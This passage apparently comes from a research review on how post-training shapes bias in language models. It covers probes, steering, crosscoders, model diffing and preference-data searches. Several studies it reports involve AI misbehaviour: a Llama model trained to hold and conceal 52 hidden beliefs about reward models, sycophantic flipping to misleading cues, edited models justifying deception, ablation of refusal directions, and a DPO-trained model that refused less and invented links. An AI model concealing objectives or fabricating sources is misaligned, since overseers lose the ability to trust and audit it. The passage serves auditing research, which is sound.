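| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Before tuning, OLMo and T5 both score about zero. After tuning, OLMo's score is clearly negative and T5's is slightly positive, and the choice of dataset makes almost no difference. Tuning was therefore necessary for the bias to appear, but the base model determined its direction.

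Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a latent bias that pretraining creates and tuning brings out. They may be right, but they assume the latent bias in their causal model and don't observe it directly. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so they may have been unable to express any bias on a question-and-answer test. Alternatively, the base models may have had no such bias and learned different things from the same examples because their architectures differ. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining data, and all of these differences count as "pretraining" in the experiment.

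How much of an effect researchers attribute to each factor also depends on how much they varied it. Itzhak and colleagues compared two very different base models but only two general-purpose instruction datasets, neither written to change a bias. They suggest that developers may do better to address biases in pretraining than in post-training, which is sensible advice for a developer who plans to use ordinary instruction data. But post-training can change a bias when the data is written to favour one side. DPO on such data moved Llama's stance on abortion by as much as 0.90.

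## Comparing the two networks from the inside

A bias test detects a hidden bias only if one of its prompts brings the bias out. With open models, researchers can also look for it in the activations, the numbers a network computes between reading a prompt and choosing the next token. Comparing the activations of a matched pair could show whether post-training erased a bias or only stopped it from affecting the answers. The findings vary by type of bias, and some depend on which of the two models the researchers used to build their measuring tools.

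### What goes in and what comes out

Every layer of a language model produces an activation for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so information from the prompt has to reach the last token before it can affect the answer.

A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. Researchers fit the weights using activations from texts with known labels, such as tweets by Republicans and Democrats. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and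 1 is perfect.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that also takes an activation as input. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from the few that are active. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "anti-Biden rhetoric", though this label is a human judgment and can be wrong.

In steering, researchers push a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes, then compare the text with what it writes without the change. In activation patching, a related method, they copy an activation from one run into another and measure how the answer changes. The two runs can come from different models, as long as the models have the same architecture.

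### Information that a model has but does not use

A probe can find information that has little influence on the model's answers. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) asked the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B to name the party behind each of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on its layer 18 activations separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, and the two groups' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, that separation would allow about 83% accuracy. The activations therefore contain more information about party than the model's answers show. The probe may also be detecting topic or style, because anything that separates the labelled tweets will raise its score.

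Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. The evidence that it does is strongest when a push along the direction changes the text as predicted and an equal push in a random direction does not. Tam steered the post-trained model on 150 prompts. A leftward push made it continue "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer healthcare, and a rightward push made it predict a nightmare for taxpayers. The effect was not always as expected. On a prompt about adding judges to the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced an apparently invented quotation in which Barack Obama opposes the idea.

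A failed attempt to steer a model is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment at many layers of several models, and reports that the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between group averages. In Tam's data, that difference had an AUC of only 0.715, so the direction that best detects party may be a poor one for changing what the model writes about politics.

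### The claim that partisanship is disconnected, not erased

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used the same probe to compare the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Both received 84 unfinished sentences about contested politics, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The table gives their probe scores, where positive means Republican.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Lowest | Highest | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
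|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.500 | 1.253 | 1.753 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Post-trained | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.169 | 0.070 |

The generated text changed in a similar way. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the foundation's own voice, while the post-trained model introduced it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure intact but cuts its connection to the output, so the model only appears neutral.

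The range depends on the two most extreme prompts, but the spread of scores would narrow after post-training even without them. If the Heritage Foundation prompt, which has the highest score, were excluded, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the post-trained model's.

More seriously, Tam trained the probe on the post-trained model's activations, and acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore shouldn't be read as partisan. A trained probe tends to ignore variation among the training texts that doesn't help separate the parties, but only in the model it was trained on. If a change of topic moves the base model's activation by 10 units in a direction unrelated to party, and the cosine between that direction and the probe's is 0.05, the score moves by 0.5, which is more than the post-trained model's whole range. The base model's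 wide range could therefore be partly non-partisan variation that the probe never learned to ignore.

The scores are hard to interpret as political leaning, even in the post-trained model. The model's average score of 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, at 0.080, yet its answers were balanced. Tam traces part of this offset to a feature for formal, itemised writing, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. Most of the offset, 0.114, is a constant in the sparse autoencoder, which Tam attributes to the average position of the tweets. But the average tweet must score between the two parties' averages of −0.086 and 0.080, so it can't account for all of the 0.114.

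The sparse autoencoder provides a second kind of evidence. Tam identified five features with recognisable political content. They were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model but on none in the post-trained model, which also used far fewer features overall (244 compared with 706). The labels are imperfect, since the feature labelled as social-justice advocacy was also active in the base model on prompts about breakfast and buying a car. All five features respond to tweets in the post-trained model, where Tam first described them, so their inactivity on the prompts is compatible with the claim that post-training did not erase them.

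Prompt format could also explain some of the narrowing. The post-trained model's replies read like chat answers, so it may have received a chat template. If it did and Tam took the activation from the template's final token, which is the same for every prompt, the scores would bunch together. Laubrock cites research using crosscoders, sparse autoencoders trained on the base and chat models at once, which found that much of what chat training adds appears at the template's tokens.

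The steering experiment supports the claim most directly. Tam pushed both models along individual features on 12 prompts. When pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the post-trained model described their aims neutrally. The base model's response is good evidence that the direction has political meaning in that model too, even though Tam found it in the post-trained one. Tam adds that the partisan score moved equally in both models, but it had to, because adding a fixed amount of one direction to an activation changes its projection on another by a fixed amount, whatever the network does next.

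Tam's word "severed" is too strong for the connection, because in *The Amplifying Mirror* a push along the full partisan direction changed the post-trained model's stance. The connection seems to be weaker or to need a different push. Tam also used the full probe direction as the control instead of a random one, so the post-trained model may be harder to disturb in general.

There is good evidence that partisan information survives in this post-trained model, because the probe found it there. The evidence is weaker on whether post-training compressed that information and how completely post-training disconnected it. All of the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, and Tam warns that other developers' methods may leave a different pattern.

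Laubrock found a cleaner example of the same kind of change by controlling the training data. Two fine-tuning sets were identical except that one also included 2,000 labelled judgments about whether news texts were written by people or by AI. The added judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but made it rank human and AI chat messages in the wrong order. Probe results at the positions of the text itself changed little, so the added training had changed how the model used information it already had.

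### Directions learned separately in each model

Training a probe on each model and then testing it on the other avoids the problem in Tam's comparison. Du, Li and colleagues did this for truthfulness and refusal in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared the base models with the developers' assistant models and with versions that had received only SFT.

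The truthfulness direction barely changed. A probe trained on the base Llama's activations classified statements about cities as true or false with 95.9% accuracy when applied to Meta's assistant, compared with 94.7% for the assistant's own probe. Steering the assistant with the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering it with the assistant's own direction. The scores were 0.90 and 0.88, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal of the model's true-or-false answers.

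Refusal was different. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests. Meta's assistant refused every harmless request in the test when they added its own direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's. Removing the base model's direction barely changed how often the assistant refused harmful requests, which fell from 98% to 95%.

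Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction transfers poorly from the base model to post-trained ones. This holds for Meta's assistant, but the SFT version is a partial exception. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests, though removing that direction did not reduce its refusals of harmful ones. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests without any steering, so some refusal behaviour existed before post-training.

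To study factual knowledge, Du and colleagues used patching. They copied activations from a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, into the run for a false one and recorded where this moved the answer towards "true". The resulting maps for the base Llama and its assistant correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset. Setting all values in the lower half of the range to zero before the comparison probably made the maps look more alike, but the important positions did coincide. Patching from the base model into the assistant nearly always worked, while the reverse often failed. They take this to mean that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

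They also tested whether "entropy neurons", which adjust how sharply a model favours its most likely tokens, explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from base models. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar strengths, so these neurons do not explain the difference.

A bias could follow either pattern. If it behaves like truthfulness, a tool built on the base model should still find it in the assistant. If it behaves like refusal, post-training has created something that a direction from the base model would mostly miss.

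### Biases set off by a cue in the prompt

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that biases in how a model reacts to misleading cues look more like refusal. They studied seven such biases in five matched pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cues include a user's remark that the answer is probably C, an irrelevant fact, a poor argument for a wrong option, worked examples with wrong answers, and an invented earlier turn in which the assistant chose the wrong option.

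Each question appears with and without its cue. The model must answer with one letter, and Gupta and colleagues take the most probable of 16 letters as its answer. A question counts as flipped if the model is right without the cue but picks the cue's wrong answer with it, and as resisted if the model is right both times. They drop questions that the model gets wrong without the cue and those where the cue leads it to a third answer.

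The paper reports that four of the five base models flipped on fewer than 5% as many questions as their post-trained versions. These are counts, and the base models had far fewer eligible questions, but the appendix gives the numbers needed to calculate rates. The table counts a question once for each cue it appears under.

| Model | Base: flipped / eligible | Base: rate | Post-trained: flipped / eligible | Post-trained: rate |
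|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 / 3,173 | 0.3% | 5,953 / 12,686 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 / 3,987 | 1.6% | 5,222 / 16,458 | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 / 1,437 | 6.6% | 5,626 / 11,290 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 / 3,707 | 7.6% | 7,146 / 11,046 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 / 10,248 | 54% | 3,677 / 15,583 | 24% |

Four of the post-trained models still flip much more often than their base models. But for Mistral, the base model's rate is about 13% of the post-trained model's, whereas comparing counts gives 1.7%. The base models also received prompts laid out as turns between a user and an assistant, which is probably one reason they got so few of the original questions right.

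In the table, which leaves out third answers, the OLMo 2 base model flipped on 7.6% of the questions it knew. The figure is 5.3% when third answers stay in the total. If both figures cover the same questions, the cue led to a third answer about 30% of the time. "Resistant" would be the wrong word for these base models, because a cue that moves a model to a different wrong answer has still affected it.

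The poor-argument cue shows how much the filter can hide. For this cue, the filter left no eligible questions for OLMo 2's base model, 31 for Mistral's and 41 for Llama's. Gemma's base model had 66 and flipped on 26, or 39%, which is not far below the post-trained model's 47%. This is a weak estimate because there were so few questions, but it shows that the 1.6% average does not apply to every cue.

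### Borrowing the post-trained model's labels

Gupta and colleagues find a bias direction by subtracting the average activation for resisted questions from the average for flipped ones. They then test it on a dataset they left out. In the post-trained models, its average AUC was between 0.69 and 0.82, and it predicted flipping better than random directions did in all 116 tests.

Most base models flip too rarely for this calculation. The researchers therefore took the questions on which the post-trained model had flipped or resisted, gave them to the base model, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two groups. Because such a direction might only distinguish hard questions from easy ones, they repeated the search without the cues and subtracted the resulting AUC.

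In the four base models other than Qwen's, the cue added only 0.01 to 0.09 to the AUC. In the post-trained models, the direction beat chance by 0.20 to 0.31. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a three- to fivefold increase.

The base and post-trained models' figures have different baselines, because only the base models' figures have the effect of question difficulty removed. Measuring both from chance gives a fairer comparison. For the six cues that allow this, the average across those four families is about 0.25 above chance after post-training and 0.07 before, a ratio of 3.6, so the difference is still about as large as claimed.

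The borrowed labels are a bigger difficulty. The post-trained model's activations at the last token lead directly to its own answer, so they should predict that answer fairly well. The base model's activations are used to predict another model's answers, so some increase would be likely even if both models represented the cues equally well. The result is good evidence that the base model lacks the post-trained model's pattern of giving in to the cue, but weaker evidence that it represents the cue only weakly. The user's explicit suggestion left a clear trace in the base models, adding 0.17 to the AUC, while the other five cues added 0.03 on average.

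Steering provides evidence that the direction affects answers in the post-trained models. Pushing against it corrected 7–20% of the flipped answers while preserving at least 90% of the correct ones, whereas random pushes of the same strength corrected fewer than 5%. Most of the flips remained, so the direction is probably only part of the cause. Different cues also had different directions. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and an invented earlier answer pointed slightly away from each other (cosine −0.25), although both cues anchor the model to a wrong option.

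The researchers could examine OLMo 2's published training stages. The flip rate among questions the model knew rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The AUC was already 0.755 after SFT, compared with 0.759 in the final model, and the directions at the two stages had an average cosine similarity of 0.83. Most of the change in this model therefore came with SFT. In the newer OLMo 3, agreement with mistaken users rose sharply at DPO, so the stage that causes the change may depend on the kind of sycophancy as well as the training data.

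Qwen's pair showed the opposite pattern, with the base model giving in to 54% of the cues and the post-trained version to 24%. When given an invented earlier answer, the base model gave in on about 95% of eligible questions and the post-trained one on 28%. Gupta and colleagues point out that Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and generate some of it, which might explain the base model's behaviour, but their comparison can't test this. The same base model showed no preference for China in Bladon and Bent's geopolitical test, so a base model that behaves like an assistant on one test doesn't necessarily have the assistant's other leanings.

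### Stereotypes that stay where they were

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about social stereotypes. It compares the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The score is the difference in average log-probability per token between the stereotyped sentence and the other sentence. Post-training changed this score by between −8.9% and +14.1% across gender, race and profession. Only three of the nine changes were clearly distinguishable from zero, and all three were increases.

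To find where the preference arises, the researchers added noise to the group's name so that the model could not process it properly. They then restored one activation at a time and measured how much of the lost preference came back. The important positions were similar before and after post-training. Inserting an activation from the other model in the pair worked about as well as restoring the model's own. The difference at the group's name in the first layer was at most 0.024, where 1 is full recovery.

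Agreement is easy to find at that layer because the network has done little processing by then. The score also measures more than prejudice. In the base models, the noise removed only 40–85% of the preference, depending on the model and category. The noise may not have fully hidden the group, or the stereotyped words may be more likely whichever group the sentence is about.

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for individual neurons. The distribution across layers of neurons associated with social bias hardly changed over eight post-training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. Those checkpoints do not include the base model, so the distribution could have changed early in SFT.

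The stereotype and cue results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Preferring one ready-made sentence over another reflects word associations, which pretraining teaches directly. Giving in to a user's suggestion is a way of answering questions, and SFT teaches models to answer questions. The patching experiments on stereotypes used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so heavier post-training of larger models might change associations too.

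### Comparing the weights

Researchers can also compare the weights themselves, which requires no prompts. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U and V are two sets of perpendicular directions, one for the matrix's inputs and one for its outputs. The decomposition pairs each input direction with an output direction, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly the matrix amplifies each pair. He and Cao mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and two models fine-tuned from it, an assistant and a reasoning model.

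They found that post-training multiplied almost all the singular values by nearly the same constant, α, except in one type of attention matrix in the reasoning models, where the constant was larger. It also rotated both sets of directions in nearly the same way. If Q is the shared rotation, then approximately

W(post-trained) = (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

To test the first finding, they replaced the post-trained assistant's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. Accuracy barely changed on school mathematics (85.1% to 85.6%) but fell from 30.4% to 26.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using singular values from a differently pretrained model reduced accuracy to zero. To test the second finding, they undid the rotation on one side of the attention matrices, which also reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing the missing rotation with the one from the other side restored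 accuracy on school mathematics to 84.5%.

He and Cao interpret the uniform scaling as a change in temperature. Attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, are computed by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices. If both matrices grow by a factor α, the scores grow by α². For example, if α were 1.05, the scores would rise by about 10%, concentrating attention on fewer tokens. This might contribute to the greater certainty of post-trained models, which entropy neurons did not explain. Researchers could test the effect on bias directly by setting α back to 1 and checking whether the bias scores shrink.

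The matched rotations may only reflect nearly equal singular values. When two values are this close, rotating both pairs of directions together leaves the matrix almost unchanged, so a tiny change in the weights can produce a large rotation that is nearly the same on both sides. He and Cao interpret the rotation as the place where post-training stores what it has taught the model, but their experiments show only that the two sides must match for the network to work.

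The weights can change very little overall. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* reports that the median cosine between corresponding weight matrices in its pairs is 0.99992 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an angle of about 0.7 degrees, and 0.987 for Llama 3.2 1B, or about 9 degrees. Neither angle shows how much any bias changed, and He and Cao did not measure bias.

Weight comparisons are useful in bias research for checking that an assistant was trained from the base model it is paired with. For OLMo 2 1B, the cosine similarity between the released assistant and the released base model was almost exactly zero, but between the assistant and the last mid-training checkpoint it was 0.995. The assistant evidently came from that checkpoint, not from the model published as its base.

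## Finding changes that no test was written for

A bias test detects only the bias that its author had in mind. If researchers test a matched pair for bias about race, gender and politics, they miss all other changes, so their combined results understate how much post-training changed the model. In model diffing, researchers look for differences between two models without naming them in advance. They can start from the models' written answers, token scores or activations. Each approach produces a list of candidate changes, but the list is incomplete and doesn't give the size of each change.

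Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, give an example of what fixed tests can miss. They altered ten facts in Llama 3 8B by editing its weights directly. On a standard set of yes-or-no personality questions, the edited model scored almost the same as the original. But when it wrote freely, it kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. It was also more likely to justify harm and deception.

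### Having a language model compare the answers

Pope and colleagues found differences between two models by having one language model propose them and another check them. They grouped prompts by subject and had both models answer every prompt. A language model read about 20 pairs of answers from one group and described a difference in plain words. A second language model then read single answers to other prompts in the group, without being told which model wrote them, and scored how well each fit the description of one model or the other. If the scores separated the two models' answers, the description counted as validated. The researchers applied a statistical correction intended to keep false discoveries to 5% of the validated descriptions.

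To test the method, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. They tested each of 36 personas four times. In every run, at least one validated description matched the persona, even though the researchers had excluded the prompts written for it.

They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model. On the personality prompts, an average of 108 out of 135 descriptions passed. As expected, the trained model reasoned step by step. It also rejected harm more consistently and more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own. The researchers suggest, perhaps rightly, that it picked up these traits from DeepSeek's own training on human feedback. But base models often ramble or adopt a character when asked a question, so comparing one with almost any assistant might produce similar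 descriptions.

A validated description can still be partly wrong. For example, one validated description is that the base model tells stories, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses problematic statements. The checking model might identify the base model's answers from the stories alone, in which case passing the check would be little evidence for the other two claims.

The list also depends on the prompts. For a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions from personality prompts passed, but about 10 out of 50 from unfinished sentences about particular people and things did. The trained model more often left those sentences incomplete or got facts wrong.

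### Judging and comparing the lists

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) proposed three criteria for a good candidate: it should hold on new prompts (generalisation), tell researchers something they didn't expect (interestingness), and be neither too narrow nor too broad (abstraction). For example, "uses the | character more often" is too narrow, and "gives better answers" is too broad.

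They split generalisation into two numbers. Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the described behaviour appears in a way that distinguishes the models. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the description names the right model. Earlier work combined the two, which can hide an important difference. If we subtract the wrong cases from the right ones and divide by all prompts, the result is

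frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, and so does one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. The same score could therefore come from a rare but dangerous habit or a faint difference in tone.

Kempf and colleagues then compared two ways of producing candidates from the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group in a sentence. In the second, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes both sets of answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared.

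| Pair | Language-model method | Sparse-autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Unethical or harmful advice; much shorter answers | Overconfident, simplified advice |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Missed the assumption | Missed the assumption |
| Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables | More of the characters that form tables |

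The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the language model's descriptions were more abstract and usually easier to use. Some candidates were easy to confirm by counting. For example, tables appeared in 0.7% of the older Gemini release's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. The harmful-advice description for Qwen was right every time it applied, but it applied to only about 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%).

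The Gemma result is the most relevant to bias, and both methods failed on it. Kempf and colleagues looked into why and found that the model had never stated its assumption about the user's sex on these prompts, few of which gave it a reason to. Both methods did find real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Their lists therefore scored reasonably well despite missing the change the training was meant to produce, because the scores apply only to candidates on the list.

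Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two counts, and researchers could do the same with the lists of changes that two methods find. If one method found 20 real changes, another found 15, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. But this assumes that the methods miss changes independently. Two methods that read the same answers will both miss whatever those answers don't show, as happened with Gemma, and the estimate will be too low.

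### Ranking the tokens that rose most

A bias that never appears in a model's answers may still affect the scores of tokens that the model doesn't choose. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes in text unrelated to the training. They use logits, the raw scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities. Their standard procedure has three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
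2. At each position, subtract the original model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's, and keep the 100 tokens that rose most.
3. Count how often each token made the top 100, and list the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

At any one position, ranking tokens by the change in their logits gives the same order as ranking them by the log-ratio of their probabilities, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit within each model. Christian and colleagues weighted log-ratios by probability to keep nonsense tokens off their list. Diff Mining relies on repetition instead, so a token that jumps at a single position adds only one to its count. However, a token that rises slightly almost everywhere can reach the top of the list even if neither model would ever choose it.

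The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to conceal them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, with "Kotlin" (a programming language) ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth.

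This is impressive for a method that doesn't ask the model any questions, but finding a token related to a belief is much less informative than identifying the belief. Kocher and colleagues matched the listed tokens "aluminum", "iron" and "calcium" to a belief that answers should give a chemical element's atomic number in brackets. Someone without the list of 52 beliefs would learn from these tokens that the training involved chemistry, and probably not much more. Similarly, "Kotlin" doesn't indicate whether the model now favours the programming language, avoids it or has a view about one of its features. Common words such as "math" and "Tech" would also be easy to match to something on a list of 52 beliefs.

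The choice of text affects which beliefs are detected. Spanish and multilingual text brought out colour words, which match a belief that Spanish answers score higher if they mention a colour. But web text may not contain the situations that would reveal most biases. If post-training made a model side with landlords against tenants, the word "landlord" might rise only after a question about a dispute, and hardly at all in 1,000 random web pages.

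A single list also mixes together everything that training changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues put the logit increases in a matrix M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate it as M ≈ WH, where W and H are much smaller matrices without negative numbers. Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and W records how strong each topic is at each position. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and code comments, the topics included one for baking and one for code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalised words from the headings of the training documents, a small example of a change that nobody had planned.

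### Finding features that changed

A crosscoder looks for changes in the activations. It is a sparse autoencoder that works on two models at once. For each token of a text, it describes both models' activations with a single set of active features, then rebuilds each activation separately. Every feature therefore has one direction in the base model and another in the post-trained model. The relative lengths of these two directions indicate which model uses the feature:

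R = length in base model / (length in base model + length in post-trained model)

A feature with R near 0.5 belongs to both models. A value near 1 suggests that only the base model has it, and a value near 0 suggests that post-training added it. For example, if a feature's lengths are 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the post-trained one, its R is 0.1.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applies the method to an ordinary matched pair, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 73,728 features. As the title suggests, some apparent differences between the models come from how a crosscoder limits its number of active features. A feature that seems to belong to one model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis until a further test supports it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite recent arguments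 that interpretability research should produce claims others can falsify and reproduce.

Crosscoders can also overlook real changes. Training rewards a crosscoder for rebuilding activations accurately, and a common feature that both models share contributes far more to accuracy than a rare new one. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They also add a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two activations:

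‖(h_post − h_base) − (D_post − D_base) z‖²

Here h_post and h_base are the activations, z holds the strengths of the reserved features, and D_post and D_base contain those features' directions in the two models. Shared features can't reduce this penalty, so the reserved ones have to account for the difference. The training text includes answers that one of the two models wrote, since these are likely to contain the behaviour that changed.

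Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models with planted behaviours, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky advice. They counted a success if pushing the activations along a feature changed the planted behaviour and the texts that most activated the feature matched that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier variant with designated shared features on six, and ordinary crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one setting). By default, the crosscoders' training text included the data used to plant the behaviour, which an outside auditor wouldn't have, but the researchers report similar results without it.

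Steering with some of the features also changed the original models' behaviour. The original model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when the researchers steered it with the baking feature. At least in this case, fine-tuning may have made an existing feature easier to activate rather than created a new one.

They also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the reserved features had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked new. This check is fairly easy to pass, because identical copies have no differences to find. A harder check would compare two assistants trained on the same data with different random seeds. Some cognitive biases change sign between such runs, so researchers would want to know which differences come from chance before attributing any to the data.

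A candidate token's count shows how many positions it rose at, and R shows how differently two models use a feature, but neither number measures the size of a bias. Even a feature with R near 0 might rarely affect an answer. To measure the size, researchers have to turn the candidate into a bias test and run it on both models.

### Planted behaviours and ordinary post-training

Researchers mostly test diffing methods on models with planted behaviours because they know what the methods should find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that these models make the task unrealistically easy. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into tokens, which included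 "Culinary" for a model trained on false baking facts. When they added the averages to that model's activations as it wrote, it responded to a request for a joke with text about cake.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send the models up to five prompts. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

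Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by always representing cake, even when the text is about something else. As overfitting would imply, removing the trace made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and, in two out of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. With equal amounts of planted and unrelated documents, no agent averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means identifying only the general subject. But the mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well, which may partly explain why the trace weakened.

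Ordinary post-training, which covers thousands of subjects, left no clear trace. When the researchers compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models, the results looked much like the baselines. The one exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, and their significance is unclear. The researchers also compared base models with chat models that had a planted false belief. The agent could still identify the belief, so a small amount of narrow training left a clearer trace than all the chat training before it.

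Diff Mining copes better with mixed data than activation differences do. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens with it at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each planted one. But even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the training data was about the planted subject, and a bias in ordinary post-training data may depend on a tiny fraction of the examples. Finding a third of 52 planted beliefs, or all ten planted behaviours, therefore probably overstates how well these methods would do on a released assistant. In less artificial comparisons, researchers have mostly found differences in style or broad manner, such as the tables in Gemini's answers and the step-by-step reasoning in the DeepSeek version of Llama. The methods have yet to pass a comparable test on a subtle political or social bias that nobody planted.

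### Searching the preference data

Researchers can also look for unexpected changes before they happen, by searching the data that will cause them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* with Dolci, the Olmo team's published preference data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model. They then grouped features that tend to be active together and looked for groups that appear more in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

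For each pair of answers, a feature counts +1 if it appears only in the preferred answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over a group of features is the pair's score for that concept. The researchers compare the average score for one kind of answer pair with the average for all other pairs, because preferred answers may be longer and so activate more features of every sort. A second version of the search starts from a kind of prompt and looks for concepts that are more common in the preferred answers to those prompts than in the rejected ones.

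Bhatia and colleagues attributed small changes in stance to a small "value gap" between preferred and rejected answers. The search by Bhalla and colleagues estimates a similar gap for many concepts at once, without anyone choosing a topic. To check the predictions based on these estimates, they trained the model on the preference data with DPO and measured which concepts became more common in its answers. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9) for concepts across the whole dataset, and 58% for concepts tied to a particular kind of prompt. The test prompts came from Dolci, so both figures could be lower for prompts unlike the training data.

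The search found that some of the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model refused fewer harmful requests. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so at least part of the change was a general drop in refusals. Other findings were much more specific. The data rewarded going along with users' speculative physics and adding links to answers on sensitive subjects. The researchers found that almost all the links the trained model produced were invented. The kinds of prompt behind such findings often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

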